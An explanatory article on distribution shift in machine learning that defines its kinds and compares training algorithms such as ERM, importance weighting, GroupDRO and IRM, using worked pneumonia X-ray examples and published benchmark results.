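# Choosing a learning algorithm for distribution shift: can the method be matched to the shift?

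## What is a distribution shift, and what kinds are there?

A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the data a machine-learning model is trained on and the distribution of the data it is used on. Most of the models discussed here are classifiers, which developers build by fitting a function to examples that each pair an input X, such as an image or a row of a table, with a label Y that the function should predict. The distribution describes how often each kind of input and each label occurs, and how inputs and labels are related. The standard theory of why a fitted function works on new data assumes that the distribution stays the same. It often changes, because hospitals, cities and years differ, and researchers have responded with dozens of training algorithms meant to produce models that stay accurate anyway. Each suits some kinds of change and not others, which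 raises the question of whether a developer can find out which kind to expect and choose the algorithm accordingly.

Chest X-rays are a real example. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 radiographs from three institutions to test how well neural networks for detecting pneumonia carried over from one hospital system to another. The networks may not carry over well because hospitals collect X-rays in different ways. As Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021) note in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, these differences leave subtle traces in the image that networks easily pick up. If one hospital supplies most of the pneumonia cases, those traces predict pneumonia.

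### Why a low average error is not enough

Call the distribution on which the developer trains the source, Pₛ, and the one on which the model will work the target, Pₜ. The ordinary way to train is empirical risk minimisation (ERM): choose the function f with the smallest average loss on the n training examples,

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where the loss L measures how wrong a prediction is. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, set out the usual justification. As n grows, this average approaches the expected loss on new data, provided the new data come from the same distribution. When they come from another one, the average still converges, but to the expected loss under the source. Ten times as many scans from the same hospitals give a more precise answer about those hospitals and nothing more.

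Invented numbers illustrate how large the gap can be. Suppose a developer trains a model on scans from hospitals A and B, and A treats most of the pneumonia patients. The hospital is an attribute, a property of the example other than its label. Each combination of a label and an attribute value is a group. The error rates below are for new scans from each group, so overfitting plays no part.

| Group | Scans per 10,000 in the source | Errors | Error rate |
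|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, hospital A | 900 | 45 | 5% |
| Pneumonia, hospital B | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Healthy, hospital A | 900 | 270 | 30% |
| Healthy, hospital B | 8,100 | 81 | 1% |
| All scans | 10,000 | 456 | 4.6% |

The model relies on the hospital's traces, so it diagnoses pneumonia too often at A and misses it at B. This causes few errors on the source distribution because the groups where the model fails are small. If the pattern reverses, so that 90% of pneumonia cases come from B and 90% of healthy patients from A, and the share of pneumonia stays at 10%, the model makes 2,984 errors in 10,000, or 29.8%. Its error rate within each group has not changed.

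The worst-group error is the error rate on the group where the model does worst, here 60%. It is useful because it does not depend on the mix of groups. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) write source and target as mixtures of the same groups with different weights. The highest average loss that any weights can produce is then the loss on the worst group, so the model's average error cannot exceed 60% on any mixture of these four groups. The bound does not apply to scans from a third hospital, because they are not a mixture of these groups.

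A real dataset has a similar structure. Puli and colleagues merged two public collections, MIMIC-CXR from Boston and CheXpert from Stanford, so that 90% of pneumonia patients came from MIMIC-CXR and 90% of healthy patients came from CheXpert. In the version that Yang and colleagues use, the largest of the four groups has 299,089 training scans and the smallest has 574. ERM misclassified about half of the scans in the group where it did worst.

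### The kinds of shift

The joint distribution of inputs and labels factors in two ways, as P(X)P(Y|X) or P(Y)P(X|Y). The three oldest categories of distribution shift are defined by which factor changes.

In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes (Pₛ(X) ≠ Pₜ(X)), but the probability of each label given the input stays the same (Pₛ(Y|X) = Pₜ(Y|X)). For example, the target hospital might serve older patients, whose lungs show more scarring, but a given scan is as likely to indicate pneumonia there as at any other hospital.

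In a label shift, the class frequencies change but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, so Pₛ(Y) ≠ Pₜ(Y) while Pₛ(X|Y) = Pₜ(X|Y). For example, a bad winter might raise the share of scans with pneumonia from 10% to 30%. By Bayes' rule, an ambiguous scan that previously had a 50% chance of being pneumonia would now have about a 79% chance. A label shift therefore changes P(Y|X), but the old and new class frequencies are enough to correct for the change.

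A Y|X shift, also called concept shift, is a change in the relation between X and Y: Pₛ(Y|X) ≠ Pₜ(Y|X). The term usually refers to changes with no such easy correction. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trace many of them to variables that nobody recorded, such as patients' diet, smoking or income. For the scans, one such variable could be heart failure, which can put fluid on the lungs that resembles pneumonia. Suppose a certain cloudy pattern means pneumonia in 80% of patients without heart failure and 20% of those with it. At a hospital where 10% of the patients who show the pattern have heart failure, it means pneumonia 74% of the time; at a hospital where half of them do, it means pneumonia 50% of the time. A model that sees only the image can't give the right probability at both hospitals. Liu and colleagues expect fewer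 strong shifts of this kind in images and text than in tables, because pixels and words usually contain most of the information needed to determine the label.

The remaining kinds of shift concern attributes. In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) assume that the distribution of inputs with a given label and attributes, P(X|Y,A), stays fixed, and that only the frequencies of label and attribute combinations, P(Y,A), change.

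A spurious correlation is a link between an attribute and the label that holds in the source but cannot be relied on in the target. In the simplest case, the attribute depends on the label in the source, so Pₛ(A|Y) ≠ Pₛ(A), but not in the target, so Pₜ(A|Y) = Pₜ(A). The reversal in the example is a more severe case, and it also shows how P(Y|X) changes. Suppose the lungs in a scan from hospital A have an appearance that is four times as common in pneumonia patients as in healthy ones. In the source, hospital A has as many pneumonia patients as healthy ones, so the chance of pneumonia is 80%. In the reversed target, it has 100 pneumonia patients to 8,100 healthy ones, so the chance for the same scan is under 5%. A model that is perfect for the source is therefore wrong for the target, however much source data it was trained on, and Puli and colleagues prove that in some cases it does worse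 than a model that ignores the input.

Attribute imbalance means that some attribute value is rare in the source but not in the target (Pₛ(A=a) ≪ Pₜ(A=a)). For example, suppose hospital C supplies 2% of the training scans and a third of the target scans, and has the same pneumonia rate as the other hospitals. If the scan reveals the hospital, P(A) cancels out of Bayes' rule and P(Y|X) stays the same, so this is a covariate shift in the strict sense. The harm comes from having too few scans from C. With enough of them, a flexible model would learn to classify them under ordinary training. The heart-failure case differs only in that the image does not reveal the attribute, which makes a change in the attribute's frequency a Y|X shift.

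The last kind of shift involves unseen attribute values, where Pₛ(A=a) = 0 and Pₜ(A=a) > 0. This happens when the developer sells the model to hospital D, which supplied no training scans. Reweighting the data cannot help directly, because there are no scans from hospital D to give more weight. Wiles and colleagues treat this as the extreme case of attribute imbalance. They require at least two values of the attribute in training, so that a model has some chance to learn that the hospital should not matter.

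### How four studies divide the field

Researchers disagree about which of these kinds to separate and what to call them. Four studies matter most for choosing an algorithm. Wiles and colleagues compared methods on images, Yang and colleagues on images, text and medical records, and Liu and colleagues on tables of census and traffic data. In *OOD-Chameleon*, Jiang and Teney (2024) trained a program to pick the method. Liu and colleagues do not work with attributes, so their entries follow from their definitions.

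| Kind of shift | Wiles and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Jiang and Teney |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | spurious correlation | spurious correlation | mostly Y\|X shift | spurious correlation |
| Attribute imbalance | low-data drift | attribute imbalance | X shift | covariate shift |
| Unseen attribute value | unseen data shift | attribute generalization | X shift | no category |
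| Label shift | no separate category | class imbalance | partly X, partly Y\|X | label shift |
| Y\|X shift from an unrecorded variable | no category | no category | Y\|X shift | no category |

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) uses the coarse division into X and Y|X to choose among remedies that take very different amounts of effort: reweighting the existing data, recording a missing variable, or collecting new data from the target. Liu and colleagues adopt its method of splitting a loss of accuracy between the two kinds of shift. The finer divisions suit people who have already decided to change the training algorithm and want to know which one to use.

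"Covariate shift" is the term most likely to mislead. Jiang and Teney introduce it as a change in P(X), but they measure and vary how unevenly the training data cover the attribute, which is attribute imbalance. Their findings about covariate shift therefore have little bearing on older patients at a new hospital unless age is the attribute. Tamang and colleagues define the term strictly and then discuss spurious correlations under that heading, whereas Jiang and Teney state that a spurious correlation implies a shift of P(Y|X). Each view fits some data. A cow in a sharp photograph is recognizable on grass or on snow, so the background has no bearing on the right answer and only the inputs have shifted. When a scan is ambiguous, the background or the hospital does bear on the right answer, as in the calculation above, and the shift is one of Y|X. "Concept shift" also has a second meaning,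 since Tamang and colleagues use it for the arrival of new classes, such as a fox shown to a classifier of cats and dogs.

Papers also measure spurious correlation differently. Jiang and Teney use the share of training examples in which label and attribute agree, where 0.5 means no correlation. Yang and colleagues use normalised mutual information, which runs from 0 for independence to 1 for a perfect match. The merged X-ray dataset would score 0.9 on the first scale by construction, but it scores 0.13 on the second, against 0.67 for Waterbirds, a standard test set of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The two scores for the X-ray dataset differ mainly because pneumonia is so rare in it. If 90% of patients are healthy and 90% come from hospital B, independently of each other, label and attribute agree in 82% of cases. Jiang and Teney record the label and attribute imbalances as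 separate numbers, so they lose no information, but their figure for spurious correlation means little without them.

### What the developer may hold

A developer can act on these distinctions only to the extent that she can see them in her data. If she has labelled training scans but no record of the hospital, she can count the classes and little else, so methods that balance groups can only balance classes. She also can't tell which correlations are spurious, because a single distribution has one fixed relation between labels and inputs, as Puli and colleagues point out. With attribute labels, she can draw up the table of four groups. She may have these labels for the whole training set or only for a smaller validation set, which she uses to compare finished models. Yang and colleagues test both situations, as well as the one with no attribute labels, which they call the hardest and most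 realistic setting. Even with attribute labels, she can't tell whether the correlation will hold in the target data.

Comparing several training domains, meaning datasets from distinct places or periods, can give some evidence of which relationships are unstable. In an experiment in *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization* (2020), 90% of the pneumonia patients in one training set and 80% in another came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and the rest came from a hospital in Guangzhou. The difference suggests that the link between site and disease is unstable. In the test set, only 10% of the pneumonia patients came from the NIH, a reversal that neither training set contained.

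Data from the target give more direct evidence of the shift. Unlabelled scans from the new hospital show how the inputs differ, but not how the labels depend on them there. A few labelled scans give some evidence about P(Y|X). Liu and colleagues, for instance, add 250 labelled records from Puerto Rico to the data for an income classifier trained on 20,000 Californians. Tamang and colleagues call the problem domain generalization when the developer has no target data, domain adaptation when she has unlabelled target data, and transfer learning when some of the target data has labels.

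### Choosing an algorithm as a problem of its own

The general problem of choosing a method to suit the case predates this work. *The Algorithm Selection Problem* (Rice, 1975), a Purdue University technical report whose journal version followed in 1976, gave it the form that people still use. It defines a set of problems x, a set of algorithms a, and a measure p(a, x) of how well each algorithm performs on each problem. Running every algorithm on every problem takes too much computation, so one computes some easily obtained features f(x) and looks for a rule S that uses them to choose an algorithm, with the aim of making the performance p(S(f(x)), x) as good as possible.

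Jiang and Teney's program fits this form. The problem is a dataset with training and test parts. The features are a short list of numbers, called a dataset descriptor, that includes the size of the training set and the degree of each shift. The candidates are five training algorithms, and the performance measure is worst-group error.

Unlike sorting a list or solving an equation, learning under distribution shift usually requires the developer to choose an algorithm when half of the problem, the target, is missing. Suppose the pneumonia model has two buyers, one with the same mix of patients as the source and one with the reverse mix. The training data, and therefore the features, are identical for both. The developer would want ordinary training for the first buyer and something else for the second, but no rule S that uses only the training data can distinguish them. Jiang and Teney remove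 this ambiguity by assuming a target in which all groups are equally common, and they test on such data, so any imbalance in the training data counts as shift.

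## What does each algorithm assume about the shift?

A developer who has no data from the target has to make an assumption about the shift, and every training algorithm for distribution shift contains one. If the assumption is wrong, the algorithm can make the model worse. Most of the examples below return to the 10,000 invented scans, in which 90% of pneumonia patients come from hospital A and 90% of healthy patients from hospital B.

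### Ordinary training and importance weights

ERM assumes that source and target have the same distribution, but it can also succeed under covariate shift, where the right prediction for each input stays the same. A flexible model that has seen enough inputs of every kind then needs no correction. ERM has no protection against spurious correlations, such as the one between hospital and pneumonia. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of spurious correlations, reports that pneumonia networks have relied on cues such as the metal tokens in X-rays from different hospitals.

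Importance weighting is a remedy for covariate shift when the model is too simple to be accurate on every kind of input and has to favour some over others. It multiplies the loss on each training example by

w(x) = Pₜ(x) / Pₛ(x),

so inputs that are more common in the target count for more. The expected weighted loss on the source then equals the expected loss on the target. Summing over all x and y,

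Σ Pₛ(x) P(y|x) · [Pₜ(x)/Pₛ(x)] · L(f(x), y) = Σ Pₜ(x) P(y|x) · L(f(x), y).

Importance weighting assumes that P(y|x) is the same in source and target. In a Y|X shift, the weighted data have the target's inputs but the source's labels, so the model learns the wrong answers for the cases it will see most. The method also assumes that every input in the target occurs in the source, so it can't handle attribute values that appear only in the target.

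Even when both conditions hold, uneven weights reduce the amount of usable data. Suppose patients over 80 make up 5% of the source and 40% of the target. Each of their scans then has a weight of 8, and every other scan 0.63. A standard approximation for the effective number of examples, (Σw)²/Σw², gives about 2,800 for the 10,000 scans.

The developer also has to know the ratio, which is hard to estimate for complicated data such as images. Wiles and colleagues describe a simpler version in which the weights depend only on the label and the attributes. This version still requires the target's frequencies, so researchers often assume that all combinations of attributes are equally common. Under that assumption, importance weighting becomes group balancing.

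### Correcting for new class frequencies

In a label shift, the developer can correct a trained model by multiplying its probability for each class by the ratio of the new class frequency to the old one, and rescaling the results so that they add up to one:

Pₜ(y|x) ∝ Pₛ(y|x) · Pₜ(y)/Pₛ(y).

A network computes its probabilities from a score for each class, called the logit. Multiplying a probability by the ratio is equivalent to adding the ratio's logarithm to the logit, so the method is called logit adjustment. A related method adds log Pₛ(y) to each logit in the training loss and leaves it out when the model is in use. The added term lowers the logits of rare classes most, so the network has to learn higher logits for them. Jiang and Teney describe the effect as a relatively larger margin for minority groups. Training this way prepares the model for a target in which all classes are equally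 common.

The correction repairs predictions only if the class frequencies changed for the right reason. Suppose that 2,000 of 10,000 source scans are cloudy and 42% of these patients have pneumonia, compared with 2% of the patients with clear scans. Overall, 10% have pneumonia. A good model gives each cloudy scan a 42% chance of pneumonia, and if it picks the more likely class, it calls every patient healthy. In the target, 30% of patients have pneumonia. The correction therefore multiplies the chance of pneumonia by 3 and the chance of health by 7/9. For a cloudy scan, this gives

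(0.42 × 3) / (0.42 × 3 + 0.58 × 7/9) ≈ 0.74,

and the model now diagnoses pneumonia in every cloudy scan. The chance for a clear scan rises only to 7%, so its diagnosis stays the same.

The target could have reached 30% in two ways. In a label shift, more people have caught pneumonia, but each class looks the same as before, so 84% of pneumonia patients and 13% of healthy patients still have cloudy scans. In a covariate shift, the hospital receives more patients with cloudy scans, 7,000 in 10,000, and 42% of them still have pneumonia.

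| Target with 30% pneumonia | Pneumonia among cloudy scans | Errors per 10,000 without correction | Errors per 10,000 with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | 2,520 of 3,422 (74%) | 3,000 | 1,382 |
| Covariate shift | 2,940 of 7,000 (42%) | 3,000 | 4,120 |

The correction removes more than half of the errors under the label shift but adds 1,120 errors under the covariate shift. A developer who knows only that 30% of the target's patients have pneumonia can't tell whether the correction will remove errors or add them.

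Correcting the class frequencies does not remove a spurious correlation either. Yang and colleagues factor P(y|x) into a term for the core features that determine the label, a term for the attributes, and the class frequency P(y). The correction changes only P(y), so the model still uses whatever it learned about the hospital.

### Oversampling and undersampling

A developer who knows each example's attribute can balance the groups by undersampling or oversampling. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) defines undersampling as keeping a random subset of each group, equal in size to the smallest group. Oversampling keeps all the data but draws from every group equally often, which repeats the examples in small groups. With either method, the attribute alone no longer predicts the label in the resampled data. Both suit a target in which the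 groups are about equally common.

The Waterbirds dataset shows how differently the algorithms treat the data. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced the dataset, in which most landbirds appear on land and most waterbirds on water. The group sizes below come from *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021), whose table swaps the names of the birds and the backgrounds. The last column assumes that oversampling makes 4,795 draws, as many as there are images in the dataset.

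| Group | Training images | Images left after undersampling | Average appearances of each image with oversampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 56 | 0.3 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 56 | 6.5 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 56 | 21.4 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 56 | 1.1 |
| All | 4,795 | 224 | 1.0 |

Undersampling discards more than 95% of the images, but there are theoretical reasons to prefer it to repeating the rare ones. Showing the network the same 56 images of waterbirds on land 21 times gives it no new information about such birds. It can memorise those images and still use the background to classify all the others.

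*Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (2020) traces the failures of linear classifiers to two kinds of skew that a spurious correlation produces in the data. Geometric skew depends on the number of distinct examples in each group. A large group is harder to separate by the core features alone than a small one, so the classifier that fits all the examples most easily also uses the spurious attribute. Statistical skew depends on how often each group contributes to training by gradient descent. Copying examples evens out the groups' frequency but leaves the distinct examples unchanged, whereas undersampling changes both. Nguyen, Nagarajan and Neyshabur (2021), in *Avoiding Spurious Correlations*, interpret existing algorithms as solutions to these two failures. According to Jiang and Teney, this interpretation implies that undersampling can cope with more shifts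 than oversampling but does worse when the smallest group has few examples.

Another argument applies to support vector machines, classifiers that place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. A large group contains more extreme examples than a small one, and these can push the boundary towards the small group. If the chance of lying beyond some distance is inversely proportional to the square of that distance, the most extreme of 3,498 examples typically lies about eight times as far out as the most extreme of 56. For a normal distribution, the factor is only about one and a half. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that discarding data until all groups have the same size lowers the worst-group error when the distributions have heavy tails.

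How much undersampling hurts depends on the absolute size of the smallest group. With four groups, a smallest group of 5,000 examples leaves 20,000 in total, which may be plenty. If the smallest group has 5, only 20 remain, and the network can learn little from them. According to Jiang and Teney, Nguyen and colleagues suggest logit adjustment instead for small groups.

Balancing also does harm if the target isn't balanced. A model trained on balanced data learns that half of hospital B's patients have pneumonia. If the target has the same mix of patients as the source, where very few of B's patients have pneumonia, the model greatly overestimates their chance of having it.

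Without attribute labels, the developer can balance only the classes. In Waterbirds, undersampling the classes keeps all 1,113 waterbirds and an equal number of landbirds. Most waterbirds are still on water and most landbirds on land, so the correlation remains, and only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water are kept. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues suspect that such losses explain why undersampling the classes did badly in their experiments. Just Train Twice (JTT) tries to find the rare groups without attribute labels. It trains an ERM model briefly, then trains a second model on data that repeats the examples the first model got wrong. JTT assumes that most of these examples contradict the correlation. If many are mislabelled scans instead, it repeats those.

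### Preparing for the worst target

Group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO) does not assume that the groups are equally common in the target. It allows for any mixture of them and therefore minimises the loss on the worst group,

max over g of (1/n_g) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where the sum runs over the n_g training examples in group g. Sagawa and colleagues give each group a weight q_g, all equal at the start, and repeat four steps:

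1. Pick a group at random and draw a training example from it.
2. Compute the loss ℓ on the example and multiply the group's weight by exp(ηℓ), where η is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
4. Change the model's parameters to reduce the loss on the example, in proportion to the group's new weight.

Suppose the loss is 1.2 for pneumonia patients from B, 0.7 for healthy patients from A, 0.2 for pneumonia patients from A and 0.1 for healthy patients from B. With a step size of 0.5, one update from each group raises the weight of pneumonia patients from B from 25% to 34%, and a second round at the same losses raises it to 43%. As the model improves on these patients, their loss falls and their weight grows more slowly. Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which picked the group with the highest loss at every step, was unstable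 in some settings. For convex losses, where every local minimum is also a global minimum, they prove that the gap between their algorithm's worst-case loss and the lowest achievable worst-case loss shrinks at a rate of 1/√T after T steps.

Sagawa and colleagues prove that, for convex losses, importance weighting with the right weights can match GroupDRO, although finding those weights means solving the GroupDRO problem. Neural network losses are not convex, so suitable weights may not exist. In the paper's counterexample with two data points, GroupDRO's solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every choice of fixed weights leads to a model with a worst-case loss of 1.0.

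The difference may also matter in practice. In the MultiNLI dataset, a model has to decide whether the second sentence of a pair contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither. Negation words such as "never" are correlated with contradiction. GroupDRO clearly beat balancing here in both studies. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that balancing is too drastic for this dataset. Only about 7% of the pairs contain one of the negation words, so they think the correlation is mild and GroupDRO can counteract it without giving up as much of the data.

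GroupDRO's guarantee covers only mixtures of the groups the developer defined. It does not extend to hospital D or to an unrecorded attribute, and Nguyen and colleagues show that the group labels in standard benchmark datasets miss some of the spurious correlations. A group's loss can also stay high regardless of training, for example when the images do not reveal heart failure. GroupDRO then keeps giving that group more weight at the expense of the others.

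A more general form of distributionally robust optimisation needs no groups. The developer chooses a measure D of the distance between distributions and a radius ρ, and minimises the highest expected loss on any distribution Q within that ball:

min over f of max over Q with D(Q, Pₛ) ≤ ρ of E_Q[L(f(X), Y)].

With a very small radius, of order 1/n, this acts as a regulariser, which limits how closely the model fits the training data. A larger radius covers more shifts, including more implausible ones. In one version, any example may become up to ten times as common as in the source. The worst target then consists of the tenth of the examples with the highest losses. The pneumonia model described at the start makes 456 errors on 10,000 scans, so its error rate on the worst 1,000 would be 45.6%. That target contains every scan the model gets wrong, including any with incorrect labels, whether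 or not a real hospital could have such patients. Sagawa and colleagues use groups to avoid this pessimism.

### Why weights can lose their effect in a large network

Importance weighting, oversampling and GroupDRO all give some training errors more weight than others. But a large neural network can often fit every training example, which leaves no errors to trade off. If the loss is zero on every example, the average loss, any weighted average and the highest group loss are all zero.

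Sagawa and colleagues demonstrated the problem on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, where the task was to tell blond hair from dark. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men. The table gives the worst-group error in per cent for the same image network with different amounts of regularisation.

| Training | ERM, training images | ERM, test images | GroupDRO, training images | GroupDRO, test images |
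|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings, full training | 0.1 | 58.9 | 0.0 | 58.9 |
| Strong penalty on large parameters | 59.6 | 62.2 | 6.6 | 13.3 |
| Early stopping | 85.8 | 75.0 | 14.9 | 11.7 |

With the default settings, the network fitted every training example, so GroupDRO had no training errors to reweight and did no better than ERM. A regularisation penalty a thousand times the default, or stopping training early, prevented this perfect fit, and the group weights then determined which groups the errors fell on. Regularisation did not help ERM, which kept the average loss low by making errors on the rare group. The right kind of regularisation also depends on the network. On MultiNLI, a stronger penalty did not help GroupDRO, but early stopping did.

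Giving examples different positive weights does not change the boundary that logistic regression converges to on separable data without regularisation. This is the boundary with the widest margin, which depends only on the nearest examples, the support vectors. As Youbi Idrissi and colleagues point out, positive weights do not change which examples these are, whereas undersampling can, because it removes examples. The proof covers only linear models, but their neural networks behaved similarly. With only weak regularisation allowed, the average worst-group error rose by 12 percentage points for oversampling and 10.3 for GroupDRO, but only 1.5 for undersampling.

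Early stopping also makes oversampling more like undersampling. The first 4,795 oversampled draws from Waterbirds include every waterbird on land many times but only about 29% of the landbirds on land, so a network stopped then has trained on only a subset of the largest group.

Even a regularised network overfits small groups more than large ones. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant that the developer tunes. At C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so GroupDRO gives more weight to the waterbirds. The adjustment reduced the worst-group test error on Waterbirds from 15.4% to 9.5%. At C = 4, the adjustment was too large, and performance on the larger groups got worse.

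### Features that stay the same across domains

Invariance methods compare several training domains, such as hospitals, and are designed to make the network use only features that behave the same way in all of them. Wiles and colleagues describe the aim as learning a representation z, the network's internal summary of the input, that is independent of the attribute. CORAL and DANN implement this directly. CORAL penalizes differences between domains in the features' covariances, which measure how the features vary together. DANN trains a second network to predict the domain from z, while training the main network to make that prediction fail.

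Matching the features in this way assumes that the domains have similar class frequencies. In the example, 50% of patients at hospital A have pneumonia, but only 1.2% at B do. If z has the same distribution at both hospitals, a classifier that uses only z must diagnose pneumonia equally often at both, so its error rates at A and B add up to at least 48.8 percentage points. DANN and CORAL can remove a harmless difference between scanners, but when the hospital is strongly correlated with the disease, they may also remove signs of the disease.

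Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) allows the features to be more common in one domain than another, but requires their relation to the label to be the same. It looks for a representation Φ for which a single classifier is the best one in every training domain. The usual practical version minimises

Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ ‖∇_w Rₑ(w·Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1,

where Rₑ is the average loss in domain e and Φ also produces the prediction. The gradient measures whether scaling the predictions up or down would reduce the loss in that domain. Suppose a trace in the image means pneumonia with a probability of 90% in one domain and 80% in another. A compromise of 85% is too low for one and too high for the other, so both gradients differ from zero and the penalty discourages the use of the trace. If the probability is 90% in both domains, the trace looks as reliable as the lungs, and IRM has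 no reason to drop it.

IRM depends on training domains in which the spurious correlation varies but the relation between the core features and the label stays the same. Differences in class frequency between domains change that relation, P(Y|Φ), even for features of the lungs. IRM also can't correct a shift caused by an unrecorded variable such as heart failure, because the image may contain no feature with a stable relation to pneumonia.

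### Changing the images or the network's statistics

Data augmentation creates training examples by altering existing ones. A developer might vary the brightness and contrast of her scans, assuming that hospitals differ in both and that the changes leave the diagnosis intact. Wiles and colleagues regard augmentation as an attempt to approximate P(X|Y,A), the process that produces inputs with given labels and attributes. They also approximate it with a trained model, CycleGAN, which translates images from one category to another. They use it to change one attribute of an image while keeping the others. With an accurate translator, the developer could make scans of pneumonia patients from hospital A look as if they came from hospital B, which would enlarge the smallest group without repeating any patient's scans.

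The method assumes that the alterations match the shift and preserve the label. Varying the brightness does not prepare a model for a hospital that positions its patients differently. Blurring a scan may change its correct label by hiding a faint patch of pneumonia. A learned translator may also change the label when the attribute is correlated with it. If most scans from B are healthy, the translator may learn to remove signs of disease when making a scan look like B's.

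Test-time adaptation waits until the target data arrive and then adjusts the trained model without labels. The simplest form uses batch normalisation, a step in many networks that subtracts the mean μ from a feature's value a and divides by the standard deviation σ:

(a − μ) / σ.

The network normally keeps using the μ and σ from training, but BN-Adapt recomputes them from the target data. Suppose a feature has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 in the source data, and a new scanner raises these to 5 and 2. A value of 7 from the new scanner is one standard deviation above the mean, but the old statistics would place it five above. Recomputing the statistics corrects this if the scanner affects all patients in the same way.

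If the class frequencies change instead, the recomputed statistics distort the features. For example, a feature might be 1 for pneumonia patients and 0 for healthy ones. When 10% of patients have pneumonia, the mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the normalised value for a pneumonia patient is 3. When 50% have it, both statistics are 0.5, and the value for the same patient drops to 1. The later layers of the network were trained on a value of 3, so they now receive a much weaker signal. Wiles and colleagues note that adaptive methods of this kind have no performance guarantee.

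The table lists the conditions under which each method has a justification. The information column leaves out ordinary training labels, which every method requires.

| Method | Assumption about the shift | Information needed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No shift, or a covariate shift with ample data of every kind | None | Relies on spurious correlations |
| Importance weighting | Covariate shift; the source contains every kind of target input | Ratio of target to source input frequencies | Wrong answers under a Y\|X shift; a few large weights dominate |
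| Logit adjustment for classes | Label shift | Source and target class frequencies | Spoils predictions when only P(X) changed |
| Undersampling of groups | Groups about equally common in the target | Attribute labels | Too few examples left when the smallest group is tiny |
| Oversampling of groups | Groups about equally common in the target | Attribute labels | Network memorises the repeated examples |
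| GroupDRO | Target is some mixture of the known groups | Attribute labels | No protection outside the groups; little effect at zero training loss |
| DRO over a ball | Target lies within a chosen distance of the source | The radius of the ball | Prepares for implausible targets and mislabelled examples |
| CORAL and DANN | Useful features have the same distribution in every domain | Domain labels | Remove signs of the label when class frequencies differ between domains |
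| IRM | Some features have the same relation to the label in every domain | Domain labels, with a spurious correlation that varies between domains | Keeps a correlation that is equally strong in all training domains |
| Data augmentation | Alterations resemble the shift and preserve the label | Knowledge of what will vary, or attribute labels to train a translator | Misses other changes; may alter the label |
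| Recomputed batch-normalisation statistics | Shift affects the features of all classes alike | A batch of unlabelled target inputs | Distorts the features when class frequencies change |

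## Does one algorithm win under every shift?

No algorithm has come first in every large comparison since 2020. This is expected from the algorithms' assumptions, but those assumptions don't establish how large the differences are or whether they depend on the kind of shift. For some kinds they do, since balancing the data often produces large gains when the label is correlated with an attribute or when some classes are rare. When the target data contain attribute values absent from the training data, most differences between training algorithms are small, and the algorithms' ranking changes from dataset to dataset.

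### ERM as a serious competitor

New algorithms for domain generalization used to appear every year, each tested with its own datasets, networks and tuning. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ERM with eight of its competitors under the same conditions. Its benchmark, DomainBed, has seven image datasets, each divided into domains. PACS, for example, shows the same kinds of objects in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained on all but one domain, measured accuracy on the one left out, and repeated this for every domain. They tried 20 random settings of each algorithm's hyperparameters, which are quantities, such as the step size, that a developer fixes before training. They repeated the whole study three times with new random choices and trained 45,900 networks in total.

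The table gives accuracies in per cent on the hidden domains, with hyperparameters chosen on held-out data from the training domains.

| Dataset | ERM | Best of the other eight | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST (red and green digits) | 52.0 | 52.0 (GroupDRO) | 0.0 |
| Rotated MNIST (digits at six angles) | 98.0 | 98.1 (four algorithms) | 0.1 |
| VLCS (photographs from four collections) | 77.4 | 78.7 (DANN) | 1.3 |
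| PACS | 85.7 | 86.0 (CORAL) | 0.3 |
| Office-Home (everyday objects in four styles) | 67.5 | 69.0 (Mixup) | 1.5 |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | 47.2 | 49.3 (MMD) | 2.1 |
| DomainNet (objects in six styles) | 41.2 | 41.8 (CORAL, MLDG) | 0.6 |

Mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels, MMD matches the distribution of features across domains, and MLDG simulates a change of domain during training. CORAL had the best average over the seven datasets, 67.2% against 67.0% for ERM. Knowing the best algorithm for each dataset in advance would have raised the average to 67.8%, but a wrong choice could lower the score by much more. On DomainNet, GroupDRO scored 33.7%, 7.5 points below ERM.

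ERM also beat the best published result on all four datasets where the authors compared the two, for example by 67.5% to 65.5% on Office-Home. They suspect the gains came from a larger network, stronger augmentation and careful tuning. Some earlier algorithms may therefore have looked good because their inventors compared them with a weak version of ERM.

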